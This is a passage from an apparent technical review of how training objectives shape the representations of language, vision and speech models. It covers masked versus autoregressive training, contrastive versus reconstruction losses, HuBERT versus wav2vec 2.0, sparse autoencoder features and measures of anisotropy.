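A ratio of 1 means the detour changed the layer no more than a new seed would. In the 22-layer French model, the ratio was between 5 and 44 in layers 0 to 7 and close to 1 in the middle and deep layers. The change also persisted through renewed masked training. The average value of 1 − CKA was 56.5% after 1.5 billion tokens and moved by only 0.6 points over the next 8 billion.

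The two masked runs, which used different seeds as a control, already differed by 49.7% on average. Without the second seed, the whole 56.5% difference would have appeared to come from the objective.

The ratio may make the trace look more confined to the early layers than it is. Since 1 − CKA cannot exceed 1, a ratio of at least 5 means that the two masked runs differed by at most 0.2 in each early layer. If 49.7% is a plain average over the 22 layers, the two runs must have differed by about 0.67 or more on average in the other 14. The ratio in a typical deep layer then could not be much above 1.5, however large the detour's effect there.

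Freezing parts of the network during the detour gives better evidence that the benefit depended on changes to the early layers. On eight French tasks, the average F1 score was 61.6% with the detour and 58.9% without it. Freezing layers 0 to 7 during next-token training lowered the score to 59.3%, while freezing layers 8 to 14 lowered it only to 61.2%.

Those changes do not work when moved to another model on their own. In classifying clinical cases, a linear probe scored 39.9% on the detour model and 32.8% on the masked one. When Touchent and de la Clergerie copied the detour model's early layers into the masked model, the score fell slightly, to 31.9%. Copying the middle layers raised it to 35.3%. Presumably each model's later layers had adapted to its own early ones.

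It remains unclear which aspect of next-token training leaves the trace. The detour changed the direction of attention and the prediction target, and it raised the share of tokens with a prediction error from 30% to 100%. Touchent and de la Clergerie favour the last explanation. In a reverse test, they switched Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, an autoregressive model, to masked training and then back to next-token training. The result differed from the undisturbed model by 26.3%, compared with 67.2% for a masked model of 350 million parameters. This is consistent with dense next-token training overwriting more of the earlier training, but the two models also come from different families and work in different languages.

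### Why masking might link similar texts

In *Look Ahead or Look Around?* (2024), Zhang, Du and colleagues propose a reason why masked models are better at classification than autoregressive ones. Their argument uses a table with a row for every context and a column for every target token. Each cell gives the probability that training pairs the two. Two contexts are linked if they can have the same target. For example, "She adopted a stray" and "He fed the" are linked because "cat" can complete both. If many links connect the texts of one class, a model with few dimensions will place those texts close together, and a linear classifier can then separate the classes.

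To make this precise, they replace the cross-entropy with a simpler squared loss. Minimising it gives the best low-rank approximation of the matrix

$$\bar A_{xy} = \frac{P(x,y)}{\sqrt{P(x)\,P(y)}},$$

where $x$ is a context and $y$ a target. An activation with $t$ dimensions captures the $t$ largest singular values of this matrix, and the classifier's error is at most

$$c_1\sum_{j>t}\sigma_j^4 + c_2\,\alpha.$$

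Here $\sigma_j$ is the $j$-th largest singular value, $\alpha$ is the probability that a context and its target belong to different classes, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. More links between contexts make the singular values smaller and lower the bound.

Zhang and colleagues then calculate the singular values for an artificial language with $r$ classes and texts of $s$ tokens. Each position in each class has its own set of equally likely words. In autoregressive training, a context of three tokens always predicts the fourth, so contexts of different lengths never share a target. Each class falls apart into $s$ unconnected groups, and the matrix has $rs$ singular values equal to 1. A masked context can predict any hidden position, which joins the groups. Only the first $r$ singular values are then 1, and if a fraction $\rho$ of the tokens is hidden, the others fall to

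$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-\rho)}{s\rho\,(s-1)}}.$$

With two classes, texts of ten tokens and 40% masking, this is 0.41. If the activations have five dimensions, the sum in the bound is 15 for autoregressive training and about 0.42 for masked training.

The result depends heavily on each position having its own words. In real text, "cat" can be the fourth word or the ninth, so it links contexts of different lengths in autoregressive training too. If each class in the artificial language used the same words at every position, all the contexts in a class would share the same targets, and the advantage of masking would disappear. The advantage would also disappear with 20 or more dimensions, because both sums would then be zero.

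Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on real text. Output features from a masked model had larger dot products with one another than those from an autoregressive model of the same scale. They took this as a sign of stronger links, but anisotropy could produce the same result. In a more convincing experiment, they trained an autoregressive model to predict a token chosen from the next two instead of always the next one. This change raised the model's average score after fine-tuning on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, from 74.1 to 76.0. In an image model, the same change raised the accuracy of a linear probe on frozen activations from 56.2% to 59.4%.

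So more varied targets seem to help even without context from the right. But predicting two tokens ahead also requires information that predicting only the next token does not, and the model may have improved for that reason rather than because more texts were linked.

### Predicting vectors instead of tokens

A masked model has to name the exact hidden token, which gives it a reason to keep track of word identity. Boukhari (2026), in *Predict and Reconstruct*, tested whether a different target reduces this. The experiment compared an ordinary masked model with a hybrid that had the same encoder architecture, text and compute budget. The hybrid also learned to predict the activations of hidden spans of text, as computed by a slowly updated copy of itself that saw the whole text. Its loss was

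$$\mathcal L = \lambda\,\big(1-\cos(\hat h, h)\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{masked}},$$

where $\hat h$ is the predicted activation, $h$ is the actual one, the cosine is an average over the hidden positions, and the model learns $\lambda$ during training.

Linear probes for sentence meaning did about equally well on both models. For sentiment, they scored 67.6% on the hybrid and 68.7% on the masked model. For whether one sentence follows from another, they scored 50.8% and 51.4%. Probes for the most frequent token in a text did 5.5 to 9.1 points worse on the hybrid across five datasets. The hybrid's sentence vectors also pointed in more varied directions. The added target thus seems to have made word identity harder for a linear probe to recover, without making sentence meaning easier.

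The experiment was very small, with one run per model and three passes over a modest corpus. It also included no untrained model for comparison. Since word identity survives random layers, the hybrid may have lost information that was there before training, or the masked model may have made that information easier to read.

*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) argues that predicting vectors, as joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) do, suits text less well than images. The surroundings of a hidden image patch usually narrow down what it can contain, whereas a gap in a sentence often has several different answers. Suppose a hidden word is equally likely to be "hot" or "cold", and their target vectors are 1 and −1. The best single guess under squared error is 0, with an error of 1. Moving the two targets closer together lowers the error but also erases the distinction. A softmax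 can instead give each word a probability of one half. Boukhari's hybrid keeps the masked loss, which works against this collapse, so the objection is more serious for encoders trained only to predict vectors.

### Probing public encoders and decoders

Comparisons of public models lack most of these controls. In Tikhomirova and Wulff's study of 58 word properties, the decoders were far larger than the encoders. The best layer for a property was rarely in the last fifth of the network, especially in decoders.

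The size of that contrast depends on the measure. Tikhomirova and Wulff used ridge regressions, which penalise large weights, as probes. Their selectivity is a probe's $R^2$, the share of variance it explains on held-out words, minus the $R^2$ of a probe fitted to shuffled labels. The shuffled probe predicts held-out words worse than a constant guess would, so its $R^2$ is negative (−0.58 to −0.01 in this study), and subtracting it raises the selectivity. A probe with an $R^2$ of 0.4 on the real labels and −0.3 on shuffled ones has a selectivity of 0.7, while a probe with 0.5 and −0.1 has only 0.6. A layer can therefore have higher selectivity because probes overfit more there.

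When layers were ranked by plain $R^2$, the last fifth of the layers contained 29.66% of the best layers in encoders (7.41% with selectivity) and 0.52% in decoders (0.86% with selectivity). Decoders seem to make general word meaning harder to read near the output, since few of their best layers are there by either measure. Whether encoders do so to a similar extent depends on the measure. Some models also differ from the rest of their group. Several decoders, for example, spread the information over as many layers as the encoders do.

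Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, compared what later layers need from earlier ones in four autoregressive and three masked models. At six depths in each model, they split the output of the layer's feed-forward block into candidate components, using four standard matrix factorisations. They gave each component a weight between 0 and 1 and trained the weights to keep as little as possible while preserving either the activation itself or the model's output. Preserving the activation required a median of 73.0% of the candidate budget, while preserving the output required only 6.6% and lowered token-prediction accuracy by 0.8 points.

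The activations rebuilt from that 6.6% were hardly closer to the originals than a constant average would be. Most of the variation in these activations therefore has little effect on the prediction, in both kinds of model. The individual models differ widely, however. These are the median percentages kept:

| Model | Objective | Candidates | To rebuild the activation | To preserve the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
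| Pythia-70M | Autoregressive | 257 | 84.2 | 46.6 |
| Pythia-160M | Autoregressive | 385 | 75.2 | 22.9 |
| Pythia-410M | Autoregressive | 513 | 64.9 | 10.1 |
| OLMo-1B | Autoregressive | 1,025 | 20.8 | 0.6 |
| EuroBERT-210M | Masked | 385 | 73.1 | 6.6 |
| EuroBERT-610M | Masked | 577 | 57.5 | 2.7 |
| ModernCamemBERT | Masked | 385 | 73.0 | 0.8 |

Much of the trend in the last column may come from the method. It applies the same penalty for each component it keeps, so the penalty for keeping all of them is four times as large in OLMo-1B as in Pythia-70M. Three models have 385 candidates each and therefore the same total penalty, and among these the method kept far less in the two masked models than in the autoregressive one. But ModernCamemBERT is a French model and most of the test text was English, so there may have been less of a prediction to preserve. The feed-forward output is also only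 one addition to the running sum that passes through the network. In 31% of ModernCamemBERT's cases, no component had a weight above one half, which suggests that the model could make nearly the same predictions without that feed-forward block.

A third target comes closer to linear readability. Bernas and colleagues trained a linear map plus a constant from each layer to the model's output head, then chose components that preserved the resulting prediction. These components disturbed the full model's output less than those chosen for reconstruction in 59.0% of comparisons for autoregressive models, but in only 22.6% for masked ones. The output head is linear in the autoregressive models but has an extra nonlinear layer in the masked ones, so only the autoregressive models were tested with a linear readout. The difference between the two percentages could therefore come from the heads rather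 than from what the models learned.

### Sparse autoencoders in masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models are closer in size to current autoregressive models. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the diffusion model Dream-7B with the autoregressive Qwen-2.5-7B, and LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B. They trained sparse autoencoders of the same width on the same text, at the same six layers within each pair. The models in each pair match in size, but their training differed in more than the objective, so the comparison does not isolate the objective's effect.

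A common test of an SAE is to replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much the model's loss changes. In Qwen the loss rose, as it usually does in autoregressive models. In the early layers of two diffusion models, Dream and LLaDA, an SAE with few active features could lower the loss. A perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so the improvement came from what the SAE failed to reproduce, not from better features. Early layers in these diffusion models seem to contain something that slightly harms prediction, but the experiment doesn't identify it.

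Wang and colleagues also steered the models with single SAE features. They scored each feature by how much it increased the intended concept in the text, plus 0.3 times the relative fall in perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is. The Dream figures here are for SAEs trained on masked positions:

| Layer | Concept gain, Qwen | Concept gain, Dream | Overall score, Qwen | Overall score, Dream |
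|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 27 | 0.03 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.29 |

Dream scores higher overall than Qwen in five of the six layers. Up to layer 14, however, its features increased the concept no more than Qwen's did, and its higher scores came from more natural text. A large difference in concept gain appears only at layer 27, the deepest tested. Even that difference may be due to how the models generate text, because the steering acted on every position of Dream's text at each of 30 unmasking steps. The table is therefore weak evidence that masked training makes concepts easier to steer.

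Instruction tuning affected the same deep layer most. In the instruction-tuned version of Dream, SAEs trained on the base version worked almost as well as SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned version itself, except at layer 27, where the base-trained SAEs raised the loss much more.

Attention in both directions also allows a token's activations to change after the model has filled it in. In an autoregressive model, the activations stay fixed once the token has been processed, because they depend only on earlier text. In Dream, a diffusion model, the SAE features at a position kept changing after it was filled in, particularly in deep layers and when the model filled in its most confident tokens first. A probe on a diffusion model can therefore produce different results for the same word at different steps.

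### Which concepts, where and how easily

None of these comparisons found a concept that is linearly readable after one kind of training and absent after the other. The closest to an exception is a test by Touchent and de la Clergerie, who inserted an invented medical fact into French documents of 512 to 8,192 tokens. They then trained probes to detect it from the activation of a special token that represents the whole text. The probes were right 62.2% of the time after the next-token detour and 51.6% of the time after masked training alone. If half the documents contained the fact, the second figure is close to chance. But the fact may still have been readable from the activations at the words that stated it, in which case the detour changed where the model stored the information.

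There is more evidence that the two kinds of model differ in the depth at which concepts are readable. Tikhomirova and Wulff ranked the 58 properties by the depth at which each was easiest to read. Word frequency came early and emotional tone later in both encoders and decoders. The rankings of any two models correlated above 0.3, and correlations between two encoders or two decoders reached more than 0.7. The broad order is therefore similar in encoders and decoders but the details differ, although we can't separate the effect of the objective from those of size and attention.

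How easily a probe can read a concept also varies, by 5 to 9 points for word identity in Boukhari's models and by 7 points for clinical cases after the detour. Differences this large could reverse a ranking of two models, but they are too small to suggest that only one objective produces linear structure.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues have released masked and autoregressive models that differ only in the loss and the attention pattern. Researchers could run a more direct test by fitting the same linear probes to both.

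## Contrastive, reconstruction and classification training in vision and speech

Vision and speech allow cleaner comparisons of training objectives than text does. Researchers have trained the same network design on the same images with contrastive, reconstruction and caption-matching losses, and have swapped one loss for another within a single speech model. Some of the differences in probe accuracy reach 10 or 20 percentage points, which is larger than most differences between masked and autoregressive language models. These differences seem to depend mainly on what the network is trained to match or predict, and much less on the formula of the loss.

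### What a contrastive loss keeps

Contrastive image training usually creates a matching pair by altering one image in two ways, for example by cropping, mirroring or recolouring it. The altered versions are called views. Information that changes at random between views cannot help identify the match, and storing it makes the representations of matching views less similar, so training tends to remove it.

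Take images with a shape $s$ (+1 for a cup, −1 for a ball) and a colour $c$ (+1 for red, −1 for blue). Suppose the encoder outputs $(\sqrt{1-q}\,s,\ \sqrt{q}\,c)$, where $q$ is the share of the vector's squared length that goes to colour. The dot product of two images is then $(1-q)\,ss' + q\,cc'$. If the augmentation picks colours at random, the model may have to match a red cup with a blue cup while rejecting a red ball:

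| Share for colour, $q$ | Score of the blue cup (match) | Score of the red ball (non-match) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |

With $q = 0.5$ the model can do no better than chance. Against a ball, $q = 0.5$ doesn't give a larger margin than $q = 0$ for any other combination of colours either. The loss therefore favours dropping colour, and a linear probe could then no longer read it. Real augmentations change colours only partly, so real models may keep some colour information. Zimmermann and colleagues showed that contrastive training can recover the factors behind the data up to a rotation, but their result doesn't cover this case because it assumes that matching items stay close in every factor.

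If the image is instead matched to a caption, such as "a red cup", the same loss favours keeping colour, because colour helps to identify the right caption. The network can drop the direction the handle points in, which captions rarely mention. Classification is like captioning with a single word. If the label is always "cup", the network can drop both colour and direction unless they help to tell classes apart. A network that reconstructs pixels needs both.

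### Matching views or rebuilding pixels

*Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) is an early controlled comparison of three vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches. All three had the same architecture and were trained on the same ImageNet images. MoCo-v3 was trained with a contrastive loss. DINO learned to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on another view of the same image, without non-matching examples. Both are joint-embedding methods because they reward similar vectors for two views. The third model, a masked autoencoder (MAE), learned to reconstruct the pixels of hidden patches.

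MoCo-v3 and DINO had very similar representations by CKA except in their last three blocks, while MAE's were very different from both. The differences were largest in the attention and normalisation layers. A joint-embedding transformer and a joint-embedding convolutional network were also more similar to each other than a joint-embedding transformer was to MAE. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain MAE's difference, since MoCo-v3 and DINO were similar despite coming from separate runs with different losses.

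Linear probes for the 1,000 ImageNet classes showed a gap of about 9 to 10 points in the last layer:

| Accuracy of a linear probe (%) | DINO | MoCo-v3 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 77.8 | 76.3 | 67.7 |
| All layers together | 77.2 | 75.8 | 70.1 |

Some of MAE's class information was therefore in earlier layers. A three-layer probe gained another 1.3 points on MAE's last layer, so that layer also held a little class information that a linear probe could not read. Neither change came close to closing the gap.

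The ranking changed when the task required locating objects. With the networks frozen, MAE scored 30.3 on a standard object-detection measure and MoCo-v3 scored 28.8. MAE's advantage came from small objects. DINO's usual training also matches small crops to large ones. Trained this way, DINO did better than MAE, but it did slightly worse without the small crops.

To test the invariance mechanism, Shekhar and colleagues trained an image generator to rebuild pictures from a model's final vector. Whatever the vector leaves out should vary from one generated picture to the next. The generator produced objects facing either way when given joint-embedding vectors, but kept the original direction when given MAE's vectors. One would expect this difference if joint-embedding training had matched images with their mirror images.

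Fine-tuning on class labels removed much of the difference. Fine-tuned MAE was highly similar to MoCo-v3 before fine-tuning, and the attention layers that had differed most became the most similar. Including the earlier layers no longer improved a linear probe, and MAE's vectors no longer encoded which way an object faced. The effects of the original objective can therefore disappear quickly when the new task requires different information.

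Later work supports the importance of the objective but makes the similarity scores harder to interpret. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. If two models were more alike than another two on one dataset, they usually were on others too, with an average correlation of 0.76 between datasets. The consistency of these rankings depended more on the models' objectives than on their architecture or size. It was highest for models trained on images alone and lowest for comparisons between classifiers and image–text models. But the effects of objective and data are hard to separate in these public models, because only image–text models had trained on the largest datasets, and none of those models had trained on ImageNet.

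### Captions, data or loss

CLIP, a contrastive model trained on images and their captions, raises the same problem. It learned from 400 million pairs, while the original DINO learned from 1.28 million images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained both from scratch with the same architecture on the same 10 million images, for 20 passes each. Their linear probe accuracies show which of the published models' differences survive:

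| Probe task | CLIP, published | DINO, published | CLIP, same images | DINO, same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 79.5 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| Flower species | 89.7 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 80.7 |
| Bird species | 74.9 | 71.0 | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Car models | 80.8 | 61.2 | 74.7 | 54.1 |

CLIP's lead on general classes and flowers disappeared, so data or scale probably accounted for it. Its lead of about 20 points on cars did not change, and its lead on birds grew. Web captions often name a car's make or a bird's species, while two views of a photograph don't include those names.

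The remaining gap could still come from the loss or the augmentations, which changed along with the captions. A second experiment makes the loss a less likely cause. Liu and colleagues replaced CLIP's softmax over the batch with the loss used by SigLIP, a related model. This loss is computed separately for each image–caption pair. They then connected each image encoder to a language model and tested the combination on 20 sets of questions about images. Average accuracy was 41.4% with the original loss and 40.8% with the new one. By contrast, CLIP beat DINO by 7.5 points on questions that required reading text in the image.

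They also looked for image pairs that one model placed close together (cosine above 0.8) and the other far apart (below 0.5). Pairs that were close only in CLIP tended to share an object type or written words, and pairs that were close only in DINO shared colours and style. DINO's sensitivity to colour is consistent with the example of the cups, because its usual augmentations change colour only partially. Two views of one photograph still resemble each other in colour more than two random photographs do.

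With enough data, image-only training can reach CLIP's level even on text in images. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, credited much of their image-only model's success to a larger model, more data and a better training recipe. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained DINOv2 and CLIP on the same 2 billion web images, at sizes from 1 to 7 billion parameters. CLIP's average score on 16 question-answering benchmarks levelled off after 3 billion parameters, while DINOv2's kept rising and passed it at 5 billion. With 8 billion training examples, the largest DINOv2 model also caught up with CLIP on text and charts.

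These scores measure what a language model can extract after training on the encoder's output, which is a looser test than a linear probe. Language also influenced the data, because the collection's curators chose images by matching their captions to a list of concepts. Even so, captions no longer seem necessary for a model to represent written words, although they seem to make learning them more efficient. The objective still made a difference when models were trained on the same images. Fan and colleagues found that MAE models did better than DINOv2 models of the same size on questions about text and charts, but worse on other questions.

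### Features in CLIP and DINOv2

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with 24,576 features on CLIP and on DINOv2. One CLIP feature responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responded to Germany's football shirts, the Brandenburg Gate and Oktoberfest. A third responded to accidents, both in photographs of crashed cars and planes and in cartoons.

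Stevens and colleagues searched DINOv2's dictionary for counterparts to the Brazil and accident features. The closest match to the Brazil feature responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. The closest match to the accident feature did not respond to some of the examples. They conclude that language supervision, unlike purely visual training, produces such abstractions.

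The evidence supports a narrower claim, because the features were found by manually inspecting images, and a concept missing from a dictionary can still be linearly readable as a combination of several features. A linear probe for "Brazil" on DINOv2 would test this directly. A single dictionary trained on both models, such as a universal sparse autoencoder, would at least give them the same list of features. The two models also learned from different images, so we can't tell from the published pair whether the captions or the images made the difference. Captions are a plausible cause for countries in particular, because a flag and a pavement look very different but often appear with the same word.

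DINOv2 does have some abstract features. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) compared the ImageNet classes that activated each feature in a DINOv2 dictionary with the WordNet tree. In layer 36 of 40, it found 90 features that each covered all the classes in some broader category, such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, or sharks and rays. Members of these categories often look alike or appear in similar scenes, so image-only training could plausibly group them. The results are compatible with those of Stevens and colleagues, who looked for concepts that cross visual styles or depend on cultural knowledge.

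### Recognising new combinations

Another argument for linear structure is that a model must recognise new combinations of familiar concepts after training. For example, a useful image model should recognise a person on a giant cat even if its training data only show cats on people's heads. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what structure activations must have for linear probes trained on some combinations of concepts to work on all of them.

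They consider $k$ concepts with two values each, a fixed encoder, and linear probes trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy. They impose three requirements:

- Divisibility: for every combination of concepts, some activation exists that the probes would classify as that combination.
- Transferability: probes trained on any permitted set of combinations classify all combinations correctly.
- Stability: probes trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to the same image.

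The permitted sets can be all those with just over half of the combinations ($2^{k-1}+1$). Alternatively, they can be all those with one starting combination and the $k$ others that differ from it in a single concept. In either case, the activation for a combination $(c_1, \dots, c_k)$ must be a sum with one vector per concept,

$$z = u_{1,c_1} + u_{2,c_2} + \dots + u_{k,c_k},$$

and the concept directions $u_{i,1}-u_{i,0}$ must be perpendicular to each other.

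The two-bit example from the theory of identifiability shows why the right angles matter. The sheared model there stores $(a, b)$ as $(a+2b,\ b)$. Suppose a probe for $a$ is trained on three of the four combinations, stored at $(0,0)$, where $a = 0$, and at $(1,0)$ and $(3,1)$, where $a = 1$. Gradient descent converges on the boundary with the largest margin, which is the line where the first coordinate is 0.5. The fourth combination has $a = 0$ but is stored at $(2,1)$, so the probe misclassifies it. In the unsheared model, training on the same three combinations gives the same boundary, but the fourth is stored at $(0,1)$, so the probe classifies it correctly. A perfect probe also exists in the sheared model, but training on these three combinations doesn't find it.

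The theorem gives a necessary condition for generalisation but doesn't explain why training would satisfy it. Stability is a demanding condition, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation. It assumes that the encoder stays fixed while the permitted sets vary, whereas a real encoder learns from one dataset. The theorem also applies to any encoder that is read with linear probes of this kind, whatever its training objective.

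Real models only partly meet the conditions. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models on image sets that vary properties such as shape, colour and position in every combination. They measured what fraction of the variation along the probes' directions could be explained by adding one vector per concept. Trained models scored 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The average cosine between directions for different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12 in trained models and 0.32 in an untrained network. Training brought the directions closer to right angles, unlike in the language-model example, where random vectors gave the same angles as trained ones.

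Models with a higher score for additive structure were also better at recognising combinations the probes had not been trained on. This is a correlation across models, and better models may score higher on both measures. The three families had similar scores for additive structure, so caption training does not seem necessary for this kind of linearity.

### Hierarchies from captions

Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, used hierarchies to examine what CLIP's loss adds to its data. They define a hierarchy as present if every concept has a higher cosine similarity to its descendants than to concepts on other branches. "Dog" should be closer to "labrador" than to "cat", for instance. They represented a concept by the average vector of its images and counted the percentage of concepts on other branches that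 were too close:

| Image vectors | Violations (%) | With a shuffled hierarchy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5 | 51.0 |
| Untrained CLIP encoder | 27.9 | 56.8 |
| Trained CLIP | 3.0 | 32.9 |
| Random vectors | 76.0 | 76.3 |

Some of the hierarchy is thus present in the pixels. A random network preserves it, and training strengthens it. The spelling of "labrador" carries no information about dogs, so text vectors do not start with this structure, and they showed low violations only after training.

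To explain how text acquires the hierarchy, Nguyen and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which the image vectors are fixed and training adjusts only one free vector per caption. The caption of a labrador photograph may be "labrador", "dog" or "animal". The word "dog" therefore occurs with labradors, corgis and other breeds, and the loss pulls its vector towards their average. For a simple contrastive loss, the best text vector for concept $k$ is

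$$a_k \propto \bar z_k - \xi_k\,\bar z,$$

where $\bar z_k$ is the average of the images with caption $k$, $\bar z$ is the average of all images, and $\xi_k$ is a constant that depends on the caption counts. If the images form a hierarchy, these averages largely inherit it. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the text vectors have no more violations than the image vectors have violations and near-violations. The proof assumes that each caption covers its subcategories evenly and that noise is small. It extends to InfoNCE under a strong penalty on the size of the text vectors, although simulations showed the same effect with much weaker penalties.

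The captions are essential to this mechanism. When Nguyen and colleagues shuffled which images the broader words were paired with but kept the frequency of every caption, violations in the text vectors rose substantially. In their model, concepts that never occur in a caption all get the same text vector. The structure comes from the images and their pairing with captions, and the contrastive loss passes it on to the text vectors. Because the analysis holds the images fixed, it does not explain why training also improves the hierarchy among them.

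### Loss and target in speech models

The widely used speech models HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 both hide parts of a recording and learn to predict a label for each hidden frame, a short slice of sound. The labels come from grouping similar sounds automatically, without human annotation. HuBERT's softmax covers all the labels, while wav2vec 2.0 uses a contrastive loss that compares the correct label with a sample of others from the same recording. HuBERT also trains in rounds. Its first labels are clusters of simple acoustic measurements, and each later round trains a new network on clusters of the previous network's activations.

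Word and phoneme information falls sharply in the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 but not in those of HuBERT, and researchers had suspected that the models' different training losses were the cause. In *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, Huo and Dunbar (2025) trained HuBERT with each model's loss for two rounds, using the same data, labels and number of updates. They used canonical correlation to measure how strongly each layer's activations correlated with words, phonemes and speakers.

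Changing the loss had little effect, but adding a second round of HuBERT training changed the representations substantially. The peak correlation with words rose from about 0.60 to 0.66 and moved to a deeper layer. Near the output, phoneme information no longer dropped sharply, and speaker information fell. A third round further raised the word correlation and lowered the speaker correlation. Longer training does not explain these changes, because a wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many updates as two HuBERT rounds still resembled the first-round models.

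The experiment changed only the set of candidates in the softmax, so it does not test contrastive training with augmented views. Huo and Dunbar suggest that speaker information fades because the acoustic measurements used to create the first labels already suppress it. Each recording also contains only one speaker, so the model never has to compare voices.

### A readable concept can have little weight

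Probe accuracy doesn't show how much of the variance in activations a concept accounts for. Suppose an activation is $(10p,\ 0.1s)$, where $p$ represents the speech sound and $s$ the speaker. Each is +1 or −1, and they are independent. A linear probe can recover $s$ perfectly, but $s$ accounts for only 0.01% of the variance.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measured this share with an encoding probe, a linear regression that predicts the activation from known properties of the input (acoustics, speech sounds, speaker, words and syntax) rather than the properties from the activation. They left out one property and recorded how much more of the activation's variance went unexplained.

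In wav2vec 2.0, an ordinary probe identified speakers with 94.5% accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But leaving out the speaker hurt the reconstruction less than leaving out either the speech sounds or the acoustics. The speaker contributed even less in a version fine-tuned for speech recognition. In a version fine-tuned to identify speakers, leaving out the speaker left almost all the variance unexplained from about layer 7 upwards, while leaving out speech sounds or acoustics had almost no effect. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from those layers with above-chance accuracy.

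Shen and colleagues also compared word and syntax information in wav2vec 2.0 and BERT. Words contributed more than syntax in both models, and each contributed more in BERT. Syntax improved the reconstruction even when the regression already included the words, so its readability does not come only from word identity. These contributions depend partly on how many numbers describe each property. Cutting the word description from 100 numbers to 25 reduced its contribution to about 57%. Comparing one property between models is therefore safer than comparing different properties.

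The change in how the network represents speaker identity may depend on the data as much as on the training objective. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned their own version of wav2vec 2.0 on the same audiobook collection they used for testing. Another public version, fine-tuned to identify speakers in a different collection of recordings, gave results similar to the original model's in the same test. What it learned about speakers may not have transferred to audiobooks, or its fine-tuning may have changed the network less.

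## Anisotropy and what it does to measures of geometry

Many claims about the geometry of activations use cosine similarity. Cosines are hard to interpret when all of a model's activations point in roughly the same direction, a tendency called anisotropy. Autoregressive models are reputed to be especially anisotropic, which would make anisotropy an effect of the training objective. Recent experiments suggest that the optimiser and the architecture also affect it, and that strong anisotropy does little harm to linear probes.

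### Two measures that can disagree

The usual measure is the average cosine similarity between the activations $h$ and $h'$ of two randomly chosen words:

$$A = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\right]$$

$A$ is 0 if the activations spread evenly in all directions and 1 if they all point the same way. For independent draws, it equals the squared length of the average activation, once each is scaled to length one, so it detects only a shared direction. If half the activations point one way and half the opposite way, $A$ is 0 even though they all lie on one line.

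The second measure uses the eigenvalues $\sigma_i$ of the activations' covariance matrix, which give the variance along each principal component. With $p_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j \sigma_j$ as the share of variance along component $i$, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Four components with equal variance give an effective rank of 4. If one of them has 97% of the variance and the others 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. A cruder version counts the components needed to cover, say, 98% of the variance. The covariance matrix leaves out the mean, so neither version detects the shared direction that $A$ does.

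Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, reported both kinds of measure for 21 autoregressive models. These four show how far the measures can diverge:

| Model | Average cosine | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
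| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT's activations share a large offset but vary around it in thousands of directions. In Qwen3-8B, nearly all the variation around the offset lies in a plane.

### What anisotropy hides from a cosine

Suppose two activations, $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, have opposite values of a concept. Their cosine similarity is −1. Adding $(0, 3)$ to both gives $(1, 3)$ and $(-1, 3)$, which have a cosine similarity of $8/10 = 0.8$, but a probe on the first coordinate still gives 1 and −1. The difference between the activations is still $(2, 0)$, so a shared offset doesn't change a difference-of-means direction or the angle between two such directions either.

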